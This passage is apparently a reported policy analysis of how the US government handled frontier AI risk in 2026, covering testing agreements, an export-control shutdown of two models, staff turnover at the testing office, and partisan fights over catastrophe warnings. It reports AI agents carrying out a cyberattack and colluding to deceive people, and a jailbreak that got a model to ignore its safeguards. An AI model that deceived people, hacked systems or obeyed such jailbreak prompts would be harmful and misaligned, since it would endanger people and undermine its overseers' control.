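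CAISI's staff had kept testing models after Trump took office, under a new name, but the White House only began to treat the work as important in 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described the agreements as renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships and reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model was capable of, including tasks it would normally refuse. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

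In late May, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for the order, to which he had invited the heads of AI companies. Zuckerberg and Sacks had lobbied against the order, but Ars Technica reports in *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) that Trump's official reason was that it might have gone too far and become a "blocker" to innovation. The order he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the shelved draft, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), so changes to the text probably don't explain why he changed his mind.

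In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to build the testing system. It was to work roughly as follows:

- The agencies write a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattack, and the director of the NSA decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
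- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, to help protect critical infrastructure.

Every step was voluntary for the company. Trump added that nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Even so, government testers could examine a model themselves if the company agreed, which Biden's reporting rules had not provided for.

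The order did little for CAISI. Trump divided the main work among the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks. The Commerce Department only had to be consulted, through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. Four weeks earlier, NIST had called CAISI the industry's primary point of contact for testing.

Critics cited by Ars Technica thought the order, which made testing voluntary, offered a show of monitoring and would hardly affect how companies released models. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, wrote that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because it was not binding.

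### The June directive

Within ten days the administration acted much more forcefully. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and a version for the general public, Fable 5. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, telephoned Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, using prompts that got it to ignore its safeguards.

The next evening the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers, which let it restrict who may receive sensitive American technology. Anthropic said the letter suspended access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

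Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement on 2 June, but Lutnick used a different law to create what Axios called effectively a licensing regime. This was a clear departure from Vance's remark about "hand-wringing".

The government had some grounds for alarm. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so its warning was unlikely to be an attack by a political enemy. About two weeks earlier, officials had also learned that Anthropic had given a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had withdrawn that access without being threatened.

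Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models already on the market posed the same risks. It also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that many security experts who saw Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. Dean Ball, Trump's former adviser, called the directive "baffling" because the administration had been loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China.

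Some of the anger was about Anthropic's conduct. Officials complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the June order, although the voluntary system was not due until 1 August. They said it had brushed off the problem and then brought in a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat". Officials mentioned the expert's politics even though they had no bearing on whether the jailbreak worked, which shows how far politics had entered a technical argument. One person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if perfect safeguards were impossible, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

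Another official told Axios that "some of us said it was time to give them a chance", and that now "those people are questioning that". Officials who had defended Anthropic in April therefore had reason to regret it in June. They were embarrassed because they had vouched for a company, and an official who had only warned that models were becoming good at hacking would have looked rather good.

The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers were less worried than the officials who sent the letter.

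### Which risks officials named

Officials named cyberattacks more often than any other danger. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the June order, presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The order covers attacks on computer systems and the theft of American technology. In a section on crime, Trump mentions people "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", so even where the order deals with autonomous software, the danger is a person using it to commit a crime.

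The order does not mention loss of control. This affects which models the government examines, because a model is "covered" only if it is skilled at cyberattack. A model that was mediocre at hacking but lied to its operators and resisted shutdown would not qualify. Under Biden's definition, the ability to evade human control through deception was enough to raise concern about a model.

NIST's May announcement was vaguer. It refers to "national security-related capabilities and risks" without listing them, so CAISI's staff are free to test whether a model deceives its operators. Lutnick had also told them in 2025 to focus on demonstrable risks, and Mythos clearly demonstrated the risk of cyberattack.

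According to Anthropic, the June directive was about the jailbreak. The dangers Ramkumar named were all cases of misuse. He said officials feared users could get around safeguards against "cyberattacks, bioweapons, and other bad things".

Trump also signed a national security memorandum on AI a few days after the June order. In a passage that Just Security quotes, he told the security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could disable or secretly modify an AI system that the military depends on. The passage is about keeping control of AI, but it guards against a supplier like Anthropic rather than the AI itself. The rule could even make loss of control harder to prevent, because a developer that noticed its model misbehaving on a military network might need the government's permission to switch it off.

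Officials had heard of the danger of losing control of AI. On 10 June, two days before the directive, Amodei published an essay calling for compulsory testing in four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The administration's actions that month addressed cyberattack, and officials also mentioned biological weapons to reporters.

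The order may have left out loss of control for innocent reasons. Mythos had demonstrated that it could hack, and governments tend to act on dangers they have been shown. The agencies Trump gave the work to already dealt with hackers and banks. But deliberate or not, the omission had the same effect on officials who worried about loss of control. An NSA analyst could now cite the president when proposing to test a model's hacking skill, but the order gave no such backing to a test of whether the model would resist correction, and no agency had the job of receiving that proposal.

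### Collin Burns

Burns had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and was known for research on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, which is close to the centre of the loss-of-control problem. The Commerce Department nevertheless chose him in April 2026 to direct CAISI.

The Washington Post reported that he left the job after four days. According to MeriTalk's summary of the report, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

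The Commerce Department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. This account suggests that the department changed its plan before Burns had properly started.

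The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both say the department chose Burns and soon replaced him, and a director in his first week could be described as either in office or still joining. The main difference is that the Post gave a reason for the change. "A different direction" does not explain why a department would recruit a specialist and drop him days later. Fall's qualifications can't explain it either, unless the department hadn't thought of him until Burns arrived.

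The Post's explanation also fits the circumstances. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology only weeks before, and the government was defending its designation of the company in two courts. The explanation is odd in one respect, because the department must have known where its own candidate had worked, but the sequence makes sense if Commerce officials had accepted his CV and the White House had not. A later Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), supports the idea that the White House was involved in running CAISI by then. It cites a senior Commerce official's claim that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the office around that time.

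A conflict of interest would have been a respectable reason for the same decision, but the department did not give it in its statement to Mitchell. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and two months later its researchers were reportedly vouching for Anthropic's safeguards during a dispute with the government. If Burns had been their director, few people in the White House would have believed them. Agencies usually handle such conflicts by keeping a new official out of decisions about a former employer, but that would have been awkward for an office with only a handful of companies to test.

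The public record best supports the explanation that Burns lost the post because of his association with a particular company. Nothing in the record shows that a view about loss of control was the reason. His research on supervising powerful models was public when the department picked him, and probably counted in his favor, if anything. Neither account mentions service under Biden, and his time at OpenAI doesn't seem to have bothered anyone.

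The distinction may do little to reassure other researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many of the people who know how to test for loss of control, so an agency that avoids either company has fewer to choose from. Although a career officer who had never worked for either company could reasonably conclude that Burns's case was not relevant to them, a researcher at Anthropic who was considering government work would conclude that it was, and might never apply.

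### Chris Fall and the empty post

Fall had the background that Burns lacked. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and a Commerce spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" Fall would bring. In June, Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with foreign leaders at a summit.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. This is plausible, because the department had needed someone quickly after Burns. But when the department announced Fall's appointment in April, it called him the next director and, in the statement Mitchell quoted, did not describe the appointment as temporary.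 Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason for the resignation itself.

No report connects Fall's departure with a warning about AI, or says that he left because he was tired of how the administration treated CAISI, though a scientist running the office might well have been. Trump had left CAISI out of his order, and in June officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

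People on the other side of the argument were leaving too. Sacks had left his daily role earlier in the year to join the president's science advisory council, and Krishnan, who had dismissed talk of imminent AGI, planned to go by the end of June. So did a senior adviser to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was quarrelling with Bessent over who should lead on AI. With so much turnover, a resignation alone is weak evidence of what the administration would tolerate.

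Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of CAISI in addition to running NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

By then the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name did not mean the government had begun to study machines more capable than people. The office's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received.

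The White House also became more involved in the office's daily work. In October Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, critics feared that political appointees would soften findings that the technology industry disliked, while others hoped that closeness to the president would bring the testers more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether either had while the office published nothing.

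Some Republicans in Congress wanted CAISI, which Biden had created and Lutnick had associated with censorship, to be stronger and more open. In late June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte of California to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A few days later Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish research again. In the letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the office for exposing security weaknesses in Chinese models and called its staff a trusted resource for American companies. He argued entirely from security and competition with China.

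Its employees were still nervous about talking. The Associated Press learned of the new reporting arrangement from two former government officials, who would not give their names because they feared repercussions for people still working there. Who reports to whom is a much less sensitive subject than whether a model might escape its developers' control.

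## September 2026: the campaign against effective altruism

On 2 September 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, declared Anthropic "back on the right side" with the Trump administration. *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side" with Trump administration* (Curi, 2026) described this as a remarkable turnaround after months of fighting over the Pentagon contract and the June export controls. The reconciliation lasted less than two weeks, and later that month a memo circulated in the White House presenting Anthropic's chief executive as a builder of a cultish movement.

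### The calls to slow down

Warnings about AI had become harder to dismiss over the summer. In July, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of recent hacks that showed AI agents can conspire to deceive people. Such deception is closer to what researchers mean by loss of control than Mythos's hacking in April, which its testers had told it to do, though a hack still falls well short of loss of control.

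In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Employees of both companies then publicly called for a slowdown, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026).

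Trump first responded on 10 September, when reporters asked him as he left Dallas whether he had any concerns about human extinction. "No, I don't have any", he said. He was worried about losing to China, and put the American lead at about a year.

Two days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, citing the July attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend, writing that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness". He asked the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown.

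These men compete with one another, and Musk had been a major donor to Trump's campaign, so their agreement would be hard to explain by shared politics.

### The "hoax" posts

In Ireland that Sunday, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. On Monday 14 September, in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network, he wrote that the idea of AI taking control of the planet and wiping people out was a "HOAX". He listed it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and later added climate change. In a post reproduced in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

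He also made it a partisan issue by accusing Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, says this recast a complex debate in the "partisan grammar" of Trump's movement, with its hoaxes, conspiracies and traitors. The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, during an on-stage interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured thousands of executives and investors that robots would not take over. Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

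In the posts, the president denied that a machine could escape human control, which went further than anything the administration had said in 2025. Trump and Vance had rejected a whole package of AI policies that year, but without making that argument.

His denial was less consistent than it sounded. He claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He also wrote that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026). The Commerce Department had used such power in June, when its letter led Anthropic to switch off two models. He can't think AI is harmless if he takes credit for that. He seems to have objected to new rules and to the story of a machine takeover, while keeping the right to intervene when he chose.

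### The administration's reasons

Trump's first reason was China. He wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI and data centers, and that it pleased nobody except China. If the United States alone slowed down for a year, it could lose the entire lead that Trump claimed. This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but a weaker one to the coordination between countries that Altman had asked for. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, that same month, but he rejected an international slowdown anyway. He also claimed that Xi had recently promised not to obstruct the technology, but Stan (2026) points out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that he gave no source for this.

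The second reason was economic. Trump called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". He complained that Google was planning a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish sites, but Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

Trump's concern about the economy had some basis. Stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September because slower construction would reduce demand for chips and building materials. Forlini reports that some in the administration feared a slowdown could sink a stock market lifted by AI shares. Altman accepted that slowing down would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. Basu suggests that Trump also had a more personal motive, because he had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to take it from him.

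Trump also distrusted the companies. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." The question is fair, but a company that would lose customers by slowing down alone may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone. Trump's account also conflicts with David Sacks's claim, made since 2025, that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals, since the same rule could hardly both ruin a company and entrench it. Yet both men treated a request for regulation as grounds for suspicion, so they would not have counted any AI executive's call for oversight as evidence of danger.

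### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

By 15 September a Defense Department account on X had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and added that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" The account, @DoWCTO, belongs to the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who wrote the official case against Anthropic in March.

Michael also said on Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (quoted by Scribner). Press accounts repeated Hegseth's line about the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", which he had written in February. By 17 September there were enough posts that *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

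Trump had made a claim about AI that evidence could in principle support or refute. The department's slogan instead presents a choice between two loyalties, and few people who work for the Defense Department would want to choose against "Americanism". Anyone who accepted that choice could judge the people worried about OpenAI's agents without asking what the agents had done in July. Forlini thinks the purpose of the attacks was to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

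It can be reasonable to ask who is behind a warning. Most people cannot examine an AI system themselves, so they rely on others' judgement, and they have reason to trust a warning somewhat less if everyone who gives it takes money from the same donors. That reason weakens when people outside the group reach the same view. A few days before the slogan appeared, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that it was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at 10%. Hinton's work helped create the technology, and his reputation did not depend on effective altruists.

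Trump's allies had already used this method against people on their own side. In May a pro-Trump group called Humans First published a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. More than 60 people loyal to him signed it, including Steve Bannon. But effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some Trump allies wondered whether the group was a front for wealthy interests. One critique quoted in the article described a pattern of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while the donors and the agenda remained Democratic. By that reasoning, the group could be a front even if the people who signed its letter were loyal to Trump.

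### The memo

The memo began to circulate in the White House in the week of 21 September. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it with Trump in mind. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy but did not name the adviser. The memo was therefore not a government finding or an instruction to agencies, though people who could give such instructions may well have read it.

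The adviser alleged that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and described Amodei and his sister Daniela as two of the people who had built the movement's network. Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. The adviser called these ties "The Anthropic knot".

Much of the rest of the memo had nothing to do with AI catastrophe. The adviser wrote that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and now "possible machine minds over Americans". The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. The adviser did not directly connect Amodei with these ideas, but readers could make the connection themselves.

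Some of the campaign's factual claims hold up better than others. Effective altruism did fund and staff a good deal of AI safety research, and *Time* magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early employees and backers.

Effective altruism is more than a decade older than Anthropic, and Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member of the movement. Daniela Amodei has also rejected the label, and Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles that Anthropic trains into Claude, has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". None of them is neutral, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to distance itself from the movement. But even if one ignores their denials, Dario Amodei's family and funding ties to effective altruism do not make him its founder.

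The charge that effective altruists are left-wing is mostly true. In the 2024 survey that critics cite, about 70% of respondents leaned left. Their average age was 32, and 69% were male. The movement's own online forum ran the survey, and it covers only people who chose to answer. Their politics have no bearing on whether a model can deceive its operators, because engineers who run the same test should get the same result whether they are conservative or liberal.

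Some effective altruists do argue that shrimp welfare matters, and donors who want to do the most good per dollar often find that their money goes further in poor countries than in the United States. Someone who thinks that Americans should come first has a coherent reason to dislike this. But counting the welfare of foreigners or animals doesn't mean ranking them above one's own family. The philosopher Peter Singer, who says he helped to launch the movement, answered the memo in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He pointed out that donors had directed $1.4 billion, on the advice of evaluators such as GiveWell, to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good defence of the movement's charity work, though it doesn't address AI either.

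The memo's author could have found allies on the left. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in The New Republic, argued that rich people in Silicon Valley had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) described the movement's excesses as far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. Nine days earlier, Futrelle had urged readers of The Nation to be afraid of AI. He despised the movement but believed the warning, a combination the campaign did not allow for.

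### A divided administration

Some of the president's senior officials were taking the danger seriously while he was calling it a hoax. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) summarises a mid-September report in The Atlantic that the cabinet had split over whether to regulate AI. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were open to regulation, while Lutnick wanted the government to stay out of the way. Hegseth had cut ties with Anthropic, which put him at odds with Wiles and Bessent over the company.

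Two other reports described alarm as well as disagreement. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* described panic in the administration over apocalyptic warnings. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions, who said the first release of Mythos had set off days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. Both outlets are hostile to Trump and often use dramatic headlines, and the people describing the alarm were anonymous. But the basic division matches Axios's report in June that Bessent and Wiles were the officials most willing to talk to Anthropic.

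An official could be open to regulation without believing that people could lose control of AI. Bessent's known concern, for example, was what hackers could do to banks. Lutnick's position is hard to reconcile with his record, since his department had imposed the harshest control so far on an American AI model. The factions may have disagreed more about whom to trust with AI than about how dangerous it was.

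Personal dislike mattered too. Months earlier, some of Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, but the White House discouraged it. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that Trump would have found Amodei "a little too weird". They also report a view among Trump's staff and allies that Anthropic employed too many liberals from the Biden years, Democrats and "strange Californians". Objections to the company, the Democratic Party and former Biden officials had merged, and they could be made without mentioning Anthropic's views on AI.

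By December Wiles had left her post. She had coordinated the departments that deal with AI for eight months, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* said her departure left a void. Officials who had hoped she would protect a cautious proposal could no longer count on her.

### "Super intelligence"

On 21 September, Trump again insisted that robots would not be attacking people any time soon, and compared those who warned of it to people whose earlier predictions of mass death had failed, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He promised to speed up what he now called "super intelligence". The next day he told the United Nations that America would lead in super intelligence and that "globalists" would never control it, according to Clark's *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'*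 (2026) on the conservative site RedState.

An executive order that month made "Super Intelligence" the administration's name for artificial intelligence in general. On 29 September, shortly after OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, Trump met Musk and other technology executives at the White House. He was still willing to talk to people who had warned about AI.

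In October Trump became stricter about the vocabulary. He called "super intelligence" the "highly accepted new and more accurate term" for artificial intelligence, and wrote that people who refused to use it would be "THE ENEMY!" The counterterrorism scholar Jason Blazakis objected in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the word already had a meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field, and the people most worried about extinction fear these machines in particular.

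Under the new usage, if a government report warns that a superintelligence might escape human control, a busy reader could think it means the chatbot he uses at work and dismiss the warning as absurd. An analyst can instead write "systems that exceed human ability in most fields". That phrase is clear enough, but it is longer and may look like an attempt to avoid the president's word.

### What a career official could infer

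Neither the slogan nor the memo was a personnel rule. No official is publicly known to have lost a job, a clearance or a promotion because of the September campaign. Everything that follows is inference about how a sensible person would interpret the campaign.

A civil engineer at an Army depot could probably ignore them. Staff under Michael could not do so as easily, because the slogan came from their own chief. Michael oversees DARPA, which Trump's Action Plan had asked to lead research on controlling AI systems. A DARPA programme manager could still propose that research and quote the plan. But Michael had described the push for AI safety and effective altruism as products of one ideology, so the manager could not assume that he would separate the research from the movement. It would be safer to write about reliability and not mention that a system might resist its operators.

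Past associations would matter more. An official who had held a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, or attended a conference on effective altruism as a student, might reasonably decide to let someone else give the briefing on loss of control. If enough officials with that background did the same, their superiors would hear less from some of the people who knew most about the subject, even though no one had punished them.

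The "hoax" posts differed in that they also affected officials with no such past. Until September, a career officer who warned that people might lose control of AI was raising a subject the White House preferred not to discuss, but after the posts the officer was contradicting the president. The nearest precedent is General Kruse's removal after his agency contradicted Trump on Iran, though it is an inference that he was removed for that reason.

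The officer would have some leeway. Trump had ridiculed the idea of robots marching into cities, but a report on software agents that break into servers and deceive their users does not have to mention robots or extinction. An official at the Treasury, where the secretary was worried about hacking, could probably send such a report to superiors under its own title. An official at the Pentagon would have to consider who else would receive it, and might think it wiser to call it a study of cyber defense.

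## Republicans in Congress who take AI catastrophe seriously

After Trump's "hoax" posts, an official who warned of losing control of AI was contradicting the president, but not the whole Republican Party. Republicans in Congress had been arguing over AI since mid-2025, when an attempt to stop states from regulating it failed in the Senate, 99 to 1. Fear of catastrophe played only a small part in that fight. But by the autumn of 2026, a few Republican senators were describing loss of control plainly, and Congress had ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI.

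### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Some Republicans voted for the package before learning of the provision, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist congresswoman from Georgia, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. She called it "a violation of state rights" and said she would have voted no if she had known.

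Republican governors made the same objection. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 others told congressional leaders that they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but could not accept losing the power to protect their citizens. State legislators had their own laws to defend. Tennessee, for example, had passed one in 2024 to stop AI from copying singers' voices, according to Pluribus News.

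Other opponents of the moratorium were concerned about children, jobs or the power of technology companies. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared it would undo a child protection law her legislature had just passed. Steve Bannon objected to letting "these tech bros" go a decade without regulation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was among the first who wanted, in the words of the advocate Chris MacKenzie, to "burn this proposal to the ground". Hawley's concern for children is better documented. In September 2025 he chaired a hearing at which the parents of a 16-year-old testified that a chatbot had encouraged their son to take his own life.

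These objections apply even to AI that stays under human control, since a chatbot can still harm a child and a company can still replace its staff with software. Peyton Hornberger of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that the movement had "two big buckets" of concerns, immediate harms and existential threats. Most of the Republican arguments against the moratorium were about immediate harms.

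Some religious conservatives came closer to the second. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called it blasphemous to try to create something greater than the human mind. Like many people worried about extinction, he objected to superintelligence itself, but his objection would apply even to a perfectly obedient machine.

Ted Cruz, who supported the moratorium, tried to save it by negotiating a five-year version with exemptions with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her office. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to one. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because most supporters joined the winning side once they realised they would lose. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, and in September 2026 he publicly rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. Senators' votes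 on state laws were therefore a poor guide to their views on catastrophe.

The idea returned that November and split Republicans again (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). In December Trump stopped waiting for Congress and signed an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI. By the following afternoon, none of the Republicans in Congress who had been cautious about AI had condemned the order, and only one had commented, according to Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025). Bannon did attack it. Raw Story, citing The Hill, reported that Republican lawmakers who worried about jobs and children were unhappy but held back from criticising the president directly.

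One day is a short time to judge them by, but the theory of party cues would predict the contrast with July. Opposing a provision buried in a long bill is easier than opposing an order the president has signed.

### A survey of members' views

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news site, tried to record what every member of Congress thought about AI. She used their public statements and the bills they had proposed to classify them as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. She then emailed all of them to check her classifications. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and she changed some of the classifications in response.

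Mathur found enough material to classify 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, a little under half of Congress. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the other party's usual position.

The replies made the parties look slightly less divided than their public statements had. Mathur had first classed twelve more Democrats as critical, but their staff objected that the word was too simple. Those twelve amount to about nine percentage points, so the original figure for Democrats almost mirrored the Republican one. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to have its member recorded as very positive.

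The parties' views on AI were closer in 2024, when a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, told Mathur that Trump's decision to take a hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Magaziner is not a neutral source, but in his account the president took a side before his party in Congress did, as Zaller's theory requires.

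This is good evidence that regulation of AI has become a partisan issue. It is much weaker evidence about senators' views on catastrophe, which Mathur did not try to measure. She probably counted senators as critical if they worried about privacy and as positive if they wanted faster permits for data centers. A Republican who wanted more data centers but also feared that AI might escape human control could easily have ended up in the positive group.

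### The Republicans who disagreed with Trump

Within days of Trump's posts, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarises the interviews. "It's not a hoax", said Tillis. "It's a real thing." Ralph Norman of South Carolina also rejected the word "hoax", and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier".

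John Kennedy of Louisiana was the most specific. He described loss of control, speaking of "the Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". Most of the others said only that the risks were real, which could equally refer to hackers. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota commented on public opinion, calling Trump's view "the least popular position in America".

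These dozen or so lawmakers make up about one in twenty Republicans in Congress, and they may not be typical, since they were willing to give such an interview. Still, they contradicted the president by name on a subject he had just made a test of loyalty, something their colleagues had avoided in December.

Other Republicans thought the warnings were self-serving. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described some who dismissed the warnings as a money grab, and *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reported growing doubts about tech executives' motives. House Speaker Mike Johnson also suspected electoral motives. "A catastrophe is created", he said, noting that the midterms were 49 days away. He thought the companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to.

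Many people on both sides of this argument disliked the big AI companies. That dislike led Bannon and Hawley to ask for rules, and led others to disbelieve anything the companies said, including that their own products were dangerous. Believing the warnings did not commit anyone to government regulation either. Tillis wanted the industry to start with "a kind of Manhattan Project" to regulate itself.

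Senators can disagree with a president more easily than officials can, because a president can campaign against senators but cannot dismiss them. Tillis was also retiring, and Cramer and Hawley had won six-year terms in 2024. For candidates, public opinion could even make worry the safer position. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in the swing state of Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development". An Army colonel can quote these Republicans but does not have their protection, because colonels are not elected.

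### Jim Banks and the argument from China

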